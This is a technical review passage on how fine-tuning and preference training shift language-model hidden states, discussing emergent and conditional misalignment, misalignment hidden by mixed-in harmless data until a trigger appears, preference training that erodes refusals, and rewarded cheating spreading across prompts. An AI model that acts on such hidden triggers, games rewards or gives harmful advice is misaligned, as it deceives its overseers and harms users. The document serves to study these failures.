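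A constant shift in the hidden states can change behavior on some prompts and not others. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained Gemma 3 12B to make risky choices when the prompt contained a trigger and safe choices otherwise. Adding the same vector to the hidden state of the last token in every prompt produced this behavior almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind. They suggest that the vector makes the last token attend to the trigger if there is one. A model that misbehaves in only one domain may therefore still have learned a constant shift.

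### Traces of fine-tuning in unrelated text

If fine-tuning adds a constant shift, the shift should appear even on text unrelated to the fine-tuning data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for it in 33 fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had become misaligned after training on bad advice, six had been trained to hide a secret word in a guessing game, and one had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning.

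The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 samples of web text. For the first five tokens of each sample, they subtracted the original's middle-layer hidden states from the fine-tuned model's, then averaged the differences at each position. To interpret an average difference, they inserted it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a token and recorded which tokens it predicted. For a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the predicted tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". They also added a scaled-up difference to the hidden states while the model answered ordinary requests. When they asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the same Qwen model wrote about tripling risk to earn higher returns.

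An agent built on GPT-5 then used these results to guess what each model's fine-tuning had been about, and another model graded its guesses from 1 to 5. With five questions to the models, the agent scored at least 2, meaning roughly the right topic, for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. The first agent scored at least 4 for 30% of the models, and the chat-only agent for 1%.

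Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting, because all the training examples share a topic and a model can lower its loss by representing that topic all the time. They tested this on models that had learned false facts by resetting the part of each hidden state that lies along the average shift to its value before fine-tuning. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three base models. On ordinary web text, the loss fell in a Qwen and a Llama model, so the shift had been making their predictions worse there. It rose slightly in a Gemma model, but control replacements had a similar effect.

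An average difference can be large even if the change varies a lot between texts, so this doesn't prove that the shift is strictly constant. The traces were also generally weaker at later tokens. Some of the change may be in text that all conversations share, as in Nief and colleagues' experiments with system prompts. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used a model that describes hidden-state differences in words. Its descriptions named the secret word for most of their guessing-game models. The most informative tokens came before the user's question.

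Mixing other text into the training data mostly removes the traces. Minder and colleagues mixed 40,000 documents about false facts with different amounts of web text. Adding one tenth as much web text weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts the agent's average grade never exceeded 2. In a small Llama model, adding one tenth was enough to remove the traces, but the model also learned the false facts less well. Broad chat training left little or no trace. A large constant shift therefore seems to come from narrow data rather than from fine-tuning in general.

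### How much the shift varies between prompts

Wang, Engels and colleagues also examined the vectors that a single-layer LoRA adapter adds to the hidden states, using 20 tokens from a training example and 20 from a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The cosine similarity between any two of these vectors was almost always close to 1 or −1, which means nearly all of them lay close to a single line, although a rank-64 adapter could have used 64 directions. But cosine similarity ignores length, so the adapter could still have added much longer vectors to the training example than to the Trafalgar passage.

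Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, divided the output of trained adapters into a constant part, which comes from the mean input, and a part that varies with the input. Across 18 models and 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks, the constant part alone preserved 85% of the improvement from fine-tuning. The varying part alone preserved 61%, and two other ways of removing the constant part preserved 84% and 75%, so either part alone can often preserve most of the improvement. A single learned vector per layer, the same for every input, reached an average accuracy of 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the original models.

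These tests used new inputs from each adapter's training task. Such inputs share the mean of their domain as well as the common mean, so we can't infer from these tests how strongly an adapter trained on code would affect a question about cooking.

In a control, adapters with random weights changed each input in a direction that had an average cosine of 0.84 with the adapter's mean change, compared with 0.91 for trained adapters. Even an untrained adapter therefore moves all the inputs of a task in nearly the same direction, as anisotropy would predict if their hidden states are already aligned. But the random adapters' mean change had a cosine of only 0.06 with the useful vectors learned in training, compared with 0.64 for trained adapters. Alignment seems to make the shift nearly constant across inputs, while training determines its direction. The measurement probably overstates how aligned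 different texts are, because it uses the last token of each input, which in a chat prompt is usually the same formatting token.

Zhang and colleagues studied how fine-tuning changed hidden states in 32-billion-parameter Qwen models. They tried to reconstruct the change for each unrelated test prompt from the changes for the training prompts. At the last token, the cosine between the reconstructed and real changes rose steadily as they used more directions, reaching about 0.7 to 0.9 with 128. Fine-tuning therefore changed the hidden states for both sets of prompts in similar ways, but one constant vector doesn't fully describe the change.

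### A model that gives bad advice only about medicine

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues, the researchers behind *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, tried to make a model learn only the narrow behavior. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, their model gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. They then added a penalty for changing the model's answers in other domains:

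$$L = L_{\text{medical}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on advice about other subjects, which is zero if both models give every token the same probability. $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. With a strong enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. The model's geometry therefore doesn't prevent it from learning a narrow behavior.

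Some models trained with a weaker penalty also gave no misaligned answers, but they became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the fine-tuned weights. These models had learned the general change too weakly for it to affect their answers.

The researchers compared the narrow and general solutions in three forms: a single steering vector, a rank-1 adapter and a rank-32 adapter, all at layer 24 of 48. They multiplied each solution by a range of factors and measured the loss on the medical training data. The general solution reached a lower loss in every form, and usually did so with a smaller norm, meaning a smaller overall change to the model. They also mixed in noise $y$ perpendicular to the learned parameters $x$:

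$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\;x + \varepsilon\, y$$

The narrow solution's loss increased more than the general solution's at every noise level $\varepsilon$. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the steering vector and the adapters both reverted to the general solution.

The difference in loss is weaker evidence than it seems, because the narrow model also had to satisfy a second objective, and we should expect it to fit the medical data somewhat less well as a result. The return to the general solution without the penalty is more convincing, because training could have found a better narrow solution instead.

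Zhang and colleagues also searched for a narrower solution by fine-tuning a Qwen model on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. They looked for pairs of runs in which the run with lower training loss was also better aligned. On their largest sets of questions, the biggest alignment advantage was 1.5 to 4.1 points out of 100, so changing the schedule made little difference.

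Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) found in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* that the penalty reduces emergent misalignment but makes it much harder for a model to learn tasks that require large changes to its original behavior.

### Why a narrow rule might be harder to learn

In an online discussion of Soligo and Turner's result, one participant argued that a model can change its personality without learning any correlation between input and output, but must learn one to follow a conditional policy. To become generally careless, a model only has to learn how the training answers differ on average from its own. To become careless only about medicine, it also has to learn which prompts to answer carelessly, and a purely medical dataset has no examples of careful answers to other prompts.

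Another suggestion was that a conditional rule leads to a high loss when the model fails to recognize the domain. Suppose a model that always gives bad advice assigns a probability of 0.9 to each token of the training answers. Its average loss is $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.105$. A second model assigns the same probability when it recognizes a medical question, but it misses 2% of these questions and assigns only 0.01 to each token of their answers. The loss on the missed questions is about 4.6, which raises the average to about 0.195, nearly double that of the first model.

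Another participant objected that current models are very good at recognizing medical questions. A rule could also treat doubtful cases as medical. The reply was that the model only has to be slightly unsure. A question about jaw pain could be medical or dental, and a model that hedges gives the bad answer less probability than one that never hedges. This could explain why bad advice spreads from medicine to dentistry. It explains answers about world domination less convincingly, since a rule that includes all doubtful cases would still exclude them.

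Owain Evans, who works on emergent misalignment, gave a different explanation in a 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. He argued that an assistant that sabotages Python code but is otherwise ethical would be a very odd character, and that pretraining text would contain almost no examples of one. A generally bad character is more probable, so training finds it first. In this account, fine-tuning favors broad change because of what the model learned about people, not because different prompts have similar hidden states.

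### Mixing harmful and harmless examples

A developer can also add the missing counterexamples to the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes in which every fish or seafood dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was normal. They then asked the usual questions about boredom or making money, along with versions that mentioned fish or the sea. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary versions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% were when the user wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry. Evans recalled that one answer suggested stealing cargo from ships.

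The researchers call this conditional misalignment. The change affects only some prompts, but the behavior on those prompts goes well beyond poisoned recipes.

A small amount of harmless training data can hide misalignment. When insecure code made up 90% of the training data and ordinary chat the other 10%, at most 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned on the standard questions. With a system prompt to format answers as Python strings, the rates were 25.0% and 43.3%. The pattern was similar but weaker when the models were trained on chat after insecure code. After 10,000 chat examples, GPT-4o's rate was close to zero on the standard questions and 0.41% with the coding prompt.

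Dubiński and colleagues also retested the educational control, in which users ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose. When prompts resembled the training data, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time and GPT-4o did so 0.3% of the time. The educational request therefore doesn't always prevent misalignment on such prompts.

In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) treat conditional misalignment as a spurious correlation. In a mixture of bad medical advice and ordinary chat, sentences about the user's health appear only before bad answers, so the model can respond to those sentences instead of to the user's request. To break the correlation, they copied sentences about users' situations from the fine-tuning data and placed them before harmless requests with good answers.

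They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with bad security, legal and medical advice. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers when a sentence about the training domain preceded a general question. The additions were always 20% of the size of the harmful dataset:

| Training data | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice only | 63.4 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| Plus ordinary safe examples | 18.9 | 41.9 | 58.2 |
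| Plus safe examples, half with everyday context sentences | 6.0 | 15.3 | 22.3 |
| Plus safe examples, half with context sentences from the harmful data | 2.6 | 6.1 | 12.8 |

On questions without such a sentence, ordinary safe examples had already reduced misalignment from 34–38% to 2–6%. In every case, the models still gave bad answers to more than 92% of questions in the training domain. Sentences from everyday chats helped a lot even though they didn't match the domain, so the model mostly needed examples in which a good answer follows a description of someone's situation.

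Soligo and Turner had much less success with mixing in good data. Their model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad medical advice and the rest was good advice in other domains. Eliminating misalignment on general questions took about 12 good examples for each bad one, and at that ratio the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. One possible reason is that good advice about money or law resembles bad medical advice more than ordinary chat does, which makes it harder to separate from the bad advice. The models and training settings also differed.

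### Whether the common mean creates the preference

*Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) found that networks often first learn the best constant answer, which ignores the input, and only later learn to tell inputs apart. The paper proved this for simple linear networks with bias terms. Inputs that have a lot in common can lead to the same early learning without bias terms, because the component they all share receives the largest combined update.

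The example from the previous section, in which the common mean has a squared length of 0.6 and each domain's mean has 0.1, shows roughly how large this effect is. Suppose we train one linear layer with a squared-error loss on equal numbers of medical and cooking prompts, ignoring the individual parts. The target is a change of 1 in medical outputs and 0 in cooking outputs. The layer learns the average change 13 times as fast as the difference between the domains, because the relevant sums of dot products are $0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3$ and $0.7 - 0.6 = 0.1$. When it has learned 90% of the average change, it has learned 16% of the difference. By then, medical outputs have changed by 0.53 and cooking outputs by 0.37. With more training, they reach 1 and 0.

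The same calculation predicts what happens in domains that are absent from the training data. If the layer trains until it fits one harmful domain and $K$ harmless ones, the output in a new domain changes by

$$\frac{6}{6K+7}$$

of the change in the harmful domain. This is 86% with no harmless domains, 46% with one and 9% with ten. The number of prompts per domain doesn't matter if training continues long enough, because errors shrink as the layer learns. That could be why 10% ordinary chat, which covers many subjects, had such a large effect in Dubiński and colleagues' experiment. With many harmless domains, a new prompt that contains half of the harmful domain's mean gets about half the change, much like a question about a fishing trip after training on poisoned seafood.

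Rubruck and colleagues also changed the geometry directly. They trained image-recognition networks without bias terms on handwritten digits, and the networks moved toward the constant answer early in training. When the researchers placed each kind of digit in a separate part of a larger image, so that images of different digits no longer overlapped, the networks stopped doing this. This is causal evidence that similar inputs can push a network toward a constant answer. But these were small networks learning from scratch, whereas fine-tuning starts from a model that can already tell its inputs apart.

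None of the experiments on language models in this section varied the common mean while keeping the training data the same, so the common mean is only one possible reason why training favors a broad change. Soligo and Turner's steering vectors suggest that it isn't the only one. The model adds a steering vector to its hidden states on every prompt, so training the vector on one prompt affects all others, even if their hidden states have nothing in common. Yet one vector made the model misaligned only about medicine, another made it misaligned generally, and training favored the general one. Since the model adds either vector on every prompt, which one training favors must depend on how the later layers respond to them.

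## Preference and reward training

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of each training answer on its own, while preference training and common forms of reinforcement learning only compare answers to the same prompt. A shift in the hidden states that lowers the probability of the better and worse answers equally would not change that comparison. Such a shift could affect every prompt and grow throughout training while the loss kept improving. Researchers have found a shift of this kind, but neither its origin nor its effects fit the geometric explanation.

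### Why the loss barely registers a common shift

Suppose the chosen answer has a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −60. If training lowered both by 100, the margin would still be 10 and the DPO loss would stay the same, even though the model would now almost never write either answer. For any loss $\ell$ that depends only on the difference between the scores $s^+$ and $s^-$,

$$\ell(s^+ + c,\; s^- + c) = \ell(s^+, s^-) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s^+} + \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s^-} = 0$$

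The loss therefore pushes the two scores equally in opposite directions. Li and colleagues point out in *ECHO* that no amount of preference data can determine the part that both scores share.

A shift in the hidden states doesn't change both scores by exactly the same amount. If training adds a vector $\delta$ to the final hidden state at every position, the log-probability of the answer's token $y_t$ changes by

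$$w_{y_t} \cdot \delta \;-\; \log \sum_v p_t(v)\, e^{\,w_v \cdot \delta}$$

Suppose $\delta$ raises the score of one rare token by 40 and leaves all other scores unchanged. Where that token had a probability of $e^{-25}$, every other token loses about 15 nats (natural-log units) of log-probability, which divides its probability by more than three million. Both answers consist almost entirely of other tokens, so both lose about the same amount of log-probability. The margin changes only to the extent that the rare token was more plausible in one answer than in the other.

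The common mean of the pretrained hidden states doesn't cancel in the same way. Let $E^+$ be the sum of $e_{y_t} - p_t$ over the tokens of the chosen answer, and $E^-$ the same sum for the rejected one. The part of a DPO step on the unembedding matrix that works through the common mean $m$ is

$$\eta k\,(E^+ - E^-)\, m^\top$$

where $k$ is a positive factor that shrinks as the margin grows. The comparison subtracts one answer's errors from the other's, but the input $m$ remains. If chosen answers contain more apologies than rejected ones, for example, this part of the update makes apologetic words more likely on other prompts too.

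### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

Preference training often lowers the probability of the answers it is supposed to favor. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. A related result, which Li and colleagues credit to Hui Yuan and colleagues, is gradient entanglement: losses based on a margin tie the gradients of the two log-probabilities together. With $g^+$ and $g^-$ for these gradients, a step moves the weights along $g^+ - g^-$, and the log-probabilities change in proportion to

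$$\Delta \log \pi(y^+) \propto \|g^+\|^2 - g^+ \cdot g^-, \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y^-) \propto g^+ \cdot g^- - \|g^-\|^2$$

The margin always grows, because the difference between these changes is $\|g^+ - g^-\|^2$. But if $g^+ \cdot g^-$ exceeds $\|g^+\|^2$, both answers become less likely, the rejected one more so.

Razin and colleagues derived a similar condition from hidden states. They sum the final hidden states over the tokens of each answer and compute the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

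$$\text{CHES} = \Big(\sum_{k} h^+_k\Big) \cdot \Big(\sum_{k'} h^-_{k'}\Big) - \Big\|\sum_{k} h^+_k\Big\|^2$$

Here $h^+_k$ is the hidden state from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of the chosen answer, and $h^-_{k'}$ is the corresponding state for the $k'$-th token of the rejected answer. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability. The score is called "centered" because of its second term; the common mean is not subtracted. To derive the score, the researchers treated hidden states as freely trainable and replaced the coefficients that depend on the model's prediction errors with 1, because most are positive in practice.

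The common mean enters this score mainly through length. If the chosen answer has $T^+$ tokens and the rejected one $T^-$, the common mean contributes

$$T^+\,(T^- - T^+)\,\|m\|^2$$

The mean hidden state contributes nothing to the score when the two answers have equal length. With a squared length of 0.6, it contributes 3,000 when the chosen answer has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 150. The individual parts, if perpendicular with a squared length of 0.4, would contribute only −40. Razin and colleagues found that high-scoring pairs often have a longer rejected answer. They attribute this to the geometry of current models, since over 99% of the dot products between hidden states of different answers were positive in Llama-3-8B. Anisotropy could therefore worsen likelihood displacement when rejected answers are longer, but it has no such effect when the lengths match.

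To test the score, three models were trained on sets of 512 preference pairs with different scores. Sets with higher scores always caused larger falls in the log-probability of the chosen answers. The dot product between the two answers' last hidden states, a more obvious measure of similarity, didn't predict the falls.

#### From No to Yes

In their simplest experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a model on one prompt, which gave a statement to agree or disagree with, and two one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, while the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. In Gemma-2B, "No" fell from 0.65 to 0.44, and "yes" and "Yeah" were among the words that became more likely.

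This can happen because the hidden state moves along the difference between the unembedding rows of the two words. Suppose, for example, that the first coordinate stands for negation and the second for brevity, and that the rows are $(2, 1)$ for "No", $(3, -1)$ for "Never" and $(-2, 1)$ for "Yes". The difference between "No" and "Never" is $(-1, 2)$. Adding this to the hidden state changes the score of "No" by 0, "Never" by −5 and "Yes" by +4. The margin of "No" over "Never" grows as intended, but the subtraction has canceled the meaning they share, and "Yes", which means the opposite, gains the most.

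The same effect can weaken safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals to harmful answers, using pairs of answers the model had written. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. The model's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates on unseen prompts from the same benchmark fell by similar amounts. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates instead.

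Training a model on comparisons between two acceptable answers can make it give harmful ones, even when none of the chosen answers is harmful. But the test prompts were unsafe requests like those in training, so this result doesn't show narrow training changing behavior on other subjects. Training also shifted probability to a kind of answer that the models already gave fairly often, so we needn't suppose that they acquired a new character.

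#### The squeezing effect

A softmax output can make this problem worse. Ren and Sutherland studied what happens when training lowers the probability of a token $y^-$. Each token's score then changes in proportion to

$$p_v - \mathbb{1}[v = y^-]$$

The step raises the logit of every token except $y^-$, and it raises the logits of likely tokens most. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and the last one is rejected. After a step of size 1 on the logits, the probabilities are about 80%, 14%, 6% and 0.2%. The rejected token loses less than one percentage point, while the most likely token gains ten, mostly from the two tokens in between. Ren and Sutherland call this squeezing. It is strongest when the rejected token was already unlikely, so they expect it to be worst when the rejected answers come from another model or a fixed dataset.

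The analysis of squeezing suggests that it explains why chosen and rejected answers can both become less likely, and why models may start to repeat phrases. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends this analysis by showing that errors grow fastest along directions of high curvature. Both analyses treat the hidden states as fixed. Squeezing therefore concentrates probability on the tokens that were already most likely in a given context, and can't explain why a token that was almost impossible in every context would become dominant.

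### An offset that grows during preference training

This is what Li and colleagues observed. They trained Llama-2-7B on 5,383 lists of four driving answers, ranked by how severe the physical consequences would be. Their loss scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, $\bar{s}$, with no reference model. For two answers it is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\bar{s}^+ - \bar{s}^-)\big)$$

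For a list of four ranked answers, the loss compares the best answer with the other three, then the second-best with the remaining two, and so on. After 504 steps, the model ranked the best answer first in 99.5% of 600 unseen lists. But when it had to write an answer, it almost always repeated the meaningless token "textt".

Fourteen of 17 base models, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, collapsed within six times this amount of training. A single token came to dominate the output of twelve of them. Qwen2.5-14B cycled through forms of the word "collision" and Gemma-2-9B through forms of "crash". Llama-3.2-3B was the clearest exception. The log-probability of its rejected answers fell by over 30 nats per token, but its writing stayed almost as fluent as before.

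The cause was a constant shift in the final hidden states, which the researchers call the common-mode offset:

$$\bar{b} = \text{average of } \big(h_t - h_t^{\text{base}}\big)$$

where $h_t$ and $h_t^{\text{base}}$ are the final hidden states of the trained and original models at the same position. They computed the offset separately for each of 900 rejected answers. In all six runs they measured, the median cosine between these offsets and their mean was above 0.97. The offsets for chosen and rejected answers had cosines of 0.83 to 0.996.

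Adding the offset to the original model's hidden states lowered the scores of both the chosen and rejected answers by 15 to 65 nats per token in the four collapsing runs tested. The margin between them moved by only 0.2 to 2.7 nats in an average list. In the driving run, for example, the chosen answers lost 65.1 nats and the rejected ones lost 65.2.

#### Testing whether the offset causes the collapse

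Li and colleagues changed the offset in several ways:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Add the offset to the original model | The dominant token takes over on every held-out prompt |
| Add a random vector of the same length | No token takes over |
| Add the offset without its component along the dominant token's row | A different token takes over |
| Hide the offset from the rejected answers' scores during training | The offset keeps most of its length, but no token takes over |
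| Subtract half the offset's effect on the scores of a collapsed model | Degenerate answers fall from 100% to 0% |

The random vectors matter most here, because any large enough disturbance might have broken the model. The fourth change, which Li and colleagues call centering, subtracts the offset that training added, not the common mean of the pretrained hidden states. They applied it in the driving run with Llama-2.

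After the offset was removed, the model continued text normally again but still didn't produce answers in the required format, which it had never learned during training.

A token takes over only when the offset raises its score by more than the original model's preference for another token. Li and colleagues call the ratio of this increase to that preference the dose, so takeover requires a dose above 1. The dose was too low at a quarter of the offset's full strength, but exceeded 1 at nearly every position at half strength.

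#### Standard DPO does not collapse

The size of the dose depends on how long the loss keeps widening the difference between the answers' scores. Li and colleagues estimate that this effect has almost stopped when $\beta$ times the difference reaches 5. With their per-token loss and $\beta = 0.12$, that happens at a difference of $5/0.12 \approx 42$ nats per token. DPO sums the log-probabilities over the whole answer, so with $\beta = 0.1$ and an average length of 182 tokens, it happens at only $5/(0.1 \times 182) \approx 0.3$ nats per token. For SimPO, another preference loss that averages over tokens, the figure is 2.4.

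They compared these losses by training Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences between chat answers. A separate reward model judged whether each trained model's answers were better than the original's:

| Loss and amount of training | Length of offset | Dose | Degenerate answers | Wins against original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 84 | 1.92 | 99% | 25% |
| SimPO | 114 | 0.29 | 0.7% | 7% |
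| SimPO, all weights, three times as long | 85 | 1.29 | 80% | 7% |
| DPO | 14 | 0.08 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO, three times as long | 44 | 0.12 | 1% | 66% |

The 14 collapses therefore don't mean that DPO usually destroys a model. DPO also builds an offset, but it stays far below the threshold. The shorter SimPO run shows that training can also damage a model by means other than the offset. Many of its answers were strings of unrelated words, and adding its offset to the original model didn't reproduce them. Its "degenerate" rate is low because that measure counts only repetitive or nearly empty answers.

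#### Supervised training also produces an offset

An offset can form without a loss that compares answers. In a control run, Li and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B only to imitate the best driving answers. The offset reached a length of 56, compared with 93 in the collapsing run, which had a third as much training. The offsets on chosen and rejected answers had a cosine similarity of 0.99. But this offset raised no token's score by more than 3.4, so no token dominated the output. Fine-tuning itself seems to produce a constant shift, while the comparison determines its direction and length.

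This fits Minder and colleagues' finding that supervised fine-tuning leaves similar traces in the hidden states for unrelated web text. Their finding weakens the idea that constant shifts grow because they don't affect the loss, since the supervised loss does depend on the absolute probability of each answer.

### Why this offset is not anisotropy

The common-mode offset is a trained model's hidden states minus the original model's on the same text, so the common mean inherited from pretraining cancels out. A cosine of 0.97 between offsets means that training moved the hidden states in nearly the same direction, which could happen even if the hidden states themselves pointed in completely different directions.

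Pretrained anisotropy could still help the offset to form, because the same weight update changes similar inputs in similar ways. Li and colleagues didn't test this, and the amount of training their models needed to collapse gives it little support. Mistral-7B and three Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters collapsed with the basic amount. Qwen2.5-7B needed three times as much, and Qwen2.5-3B had not collapsed after the basic amount but had after six times as much. Yet in the measurements described earlier, Llama and Mistral models had lower average cosines than Qwen models. This comparison is inconclusive because the versions differed and the collapse also depends on the lengths of the unembedding rows.

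It is also unclear how far the offset spreads beyond the training domain. Li and colleagues measured it on answers from their two preference datasets. On held-out text with new phrasing, the driving offset had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the original, but they report no test of the driving model on an unrelated subject, such as cooking. In the UltraFeedback run, one vector was enough to make the dominant token the most likely one at nearly every position. This shows that a single shift can act across varied chat prompts, but because the training data was also varied, it doesn't show that the shift spreads beyond the training domain.

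The extreme outcome also differs from emergent misalignment. A model that repeats "textt" or lists forms of "crash" has stopped answering. It doesn't give coherent hostile advice, and the usual evaluations would exclude its answers for falling below their coherence threshold. *ECHO* therefore shows that a nearly constant shift can grow during training and control the output, but it offers no evidence that such a shift gives the model a new character.

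### Whether DPO works as a steering vector

Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, make a stronger claim about ordinary DPO: it changes behavior by adding one steering vector to the hidden states, and leaves what the model represents largely intact. For two one-token answers to the same prompt, the gradient with respect to the final hidden state is

$$\nabla_h L_{\text{DPO}} = -k\,(w_{y^+} - w_{y^-})$$

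where $k$ is again positive. The direction of this gradient doesn't depend on the hidden state, only on the two tokens. Raina and colleagues conclude that DPO moves the hidden states for all prompts in approximately the same direction.

That doesn't follow from the formula. Different prompts have different answers, so $w_{y^+} - w_{y^-}$ varies from pair to pair, and for longer answers it also varies from token to token. To support the claim, the researchers computed gradients at many points around a hidden state and found that they were almost parallel. But they used the same two tokens at every point, so the formula makes the gradients parallel regardless of what DPO does to other prompts.

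Their measurements of trained models are better evidence. They subtracted the final hidden states of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model from those of its DPO-trained version on held-out prompts. Most differences had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96 with their average. In the matrix of these differences, the second singular value was typically less than a tenth of the first, so one direction accounted for nearly all the change. This agrees with the high cosine similarities in *ECHO*.

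Raina and colleagues also subtracted the average difference from the trained model's hidden states, which nearly restored the original behavior. They treat this as causal evidence for a single steering direction, but the subtraction was almost certain to have this effect. If a prompt's shift has a cosine of 0.94 with the average and a suitable length, subtracting the average removes about 88% of the shift's squared length. This leaves the hidden state close to the original, and the final hidden state determines the next token. They report no control with random vectors of the same length.

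*ECHO* tests the claim more strictly, and its result counts against it. In the standard DPO run, adding the offset to the original model changed the average score of chosen and rejected answers by less than 0.02 nats per token, about as little as random vectors of the same length did. Yet the trained model's answers beat the original's on 68% of prompts. Small changes at a few important tokens might not show up in such an average, and Raina and colleagues used different data and a $\beta$ of 1 instead of 0.1. Still, the constant part of the shift in the final hidden state doesn't seem to explain most of what DPO achieved there.

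The evidence from weights is also mixed. *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) split the weight changes from preference training into their strongest directions and the rest. In all 12 settings it compared, including DPO and reinforcement learning, a few directions became dominant but many weaker ones remained. In two DPO adapters, the 16 strongest directions of each weight change produced most of the visible change in behavior, while the rest had little effect on their own. But a model restricted to the strongest directions during training didn't learn the full solution, especially for tasks unlike the training data.

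Zhang and colleagues' result doesn't directly contradict a shift in hidden states along a single direction. When a layer's inputs share a large common mean, even a weight change with many strong directions can move the layer's output by nearly the same vector on every prompt.

### What group-relative rewards cancel

Reinforcement learning can also compare answers to the same prompt. In group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, the model writes several answers, and each receives an advantage that depends on how its reward compares with the others. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, give the advantage of answer $i$ as

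$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

GRPO makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Deng and colleagues prove that when correct answers get a reward of 1 and incorrect answers get 0, GRPO amounts to preference training between the two groups. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each incorrect answer about −0.58, so the advantages in each group total about 3.46 in absolute value.

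The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so anything that all its answers share cancels. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the log-probability of answer $i$, and write it as $c + u_i$, where $c$ is the average over the group. Ignoring clipping and any penalty for drifting from the starting model, the update is proportional to

$$\sum_i A_i\, g_i = c \sum_i A_i + \sum_i A_i\, u_i = \sum_i A_i\, u_i$$

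For example, if all eight answers begin with the same sentence, the training signal for that sentence is zero. The subtraction mostly removes chance variation in a small group, because the average gradient over a model's own answers tends toward zero as the number of answers grows, even without advantages.

Overlap between different prompts doesn't cancel. Suppose one prompt has a correct answer with gradient $c + u$ and an incorrect one with gradient $c - u$. Their advantages are $+1$ and $-1$, so the update is proportional to $2u$. If a second prompt has answers with gradients $c' + u'$ and $c' - u'$, then to first order

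$$\Delta \log \pi(\text{correct}') = 2\eta\, u \cdot (c' + u'), \qquad \Delta\,\text{margin}' = 4\eta\, u \cdot u'$$

The second prompt's margin changes whenever $u$ and $u'$ overlap. If cheating differs from honest work in a similar way on both prompts, rewarding it on one prompt also favors it on the other. The common mean can contribute to this overlap because, as in DPO, comparing answers subtracts their errors but leaves the shared input in place. Group-relative advantages therefore do not prevent the spread that the geometric explanation describes.

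#### Measurements within and between prompts

Most measurements concern answers to a single prompt. Deng and colleagues took one GRPO step on a math question, measured the change in the correct answers' log-probability, and then reset the model before the next question. In models of 0.5 billion to 1.5 billion parameters, some correct answers barely gained probability or lost it. On many of these questions, the gain was several times larger when the step used only the correct answers. According to their analysis, an incorrect answer reduces a correct answer's gain more when the two have similar hidden states and prediction errors, as they do when most of the incorrect answer's reasoning is right. However, training only on correct answers lowered average test performance by 1.3%, so the incorrect answers were useful overall.

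*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) derives a similar result for models that call a search tool. Incorrect answers do more damage if their hidden states resemble those of correct ones or if the model already considers them unlikely. Both analyses concern alternative answers to the same question, so neither requires unrelated prompts to have similar hidden states.

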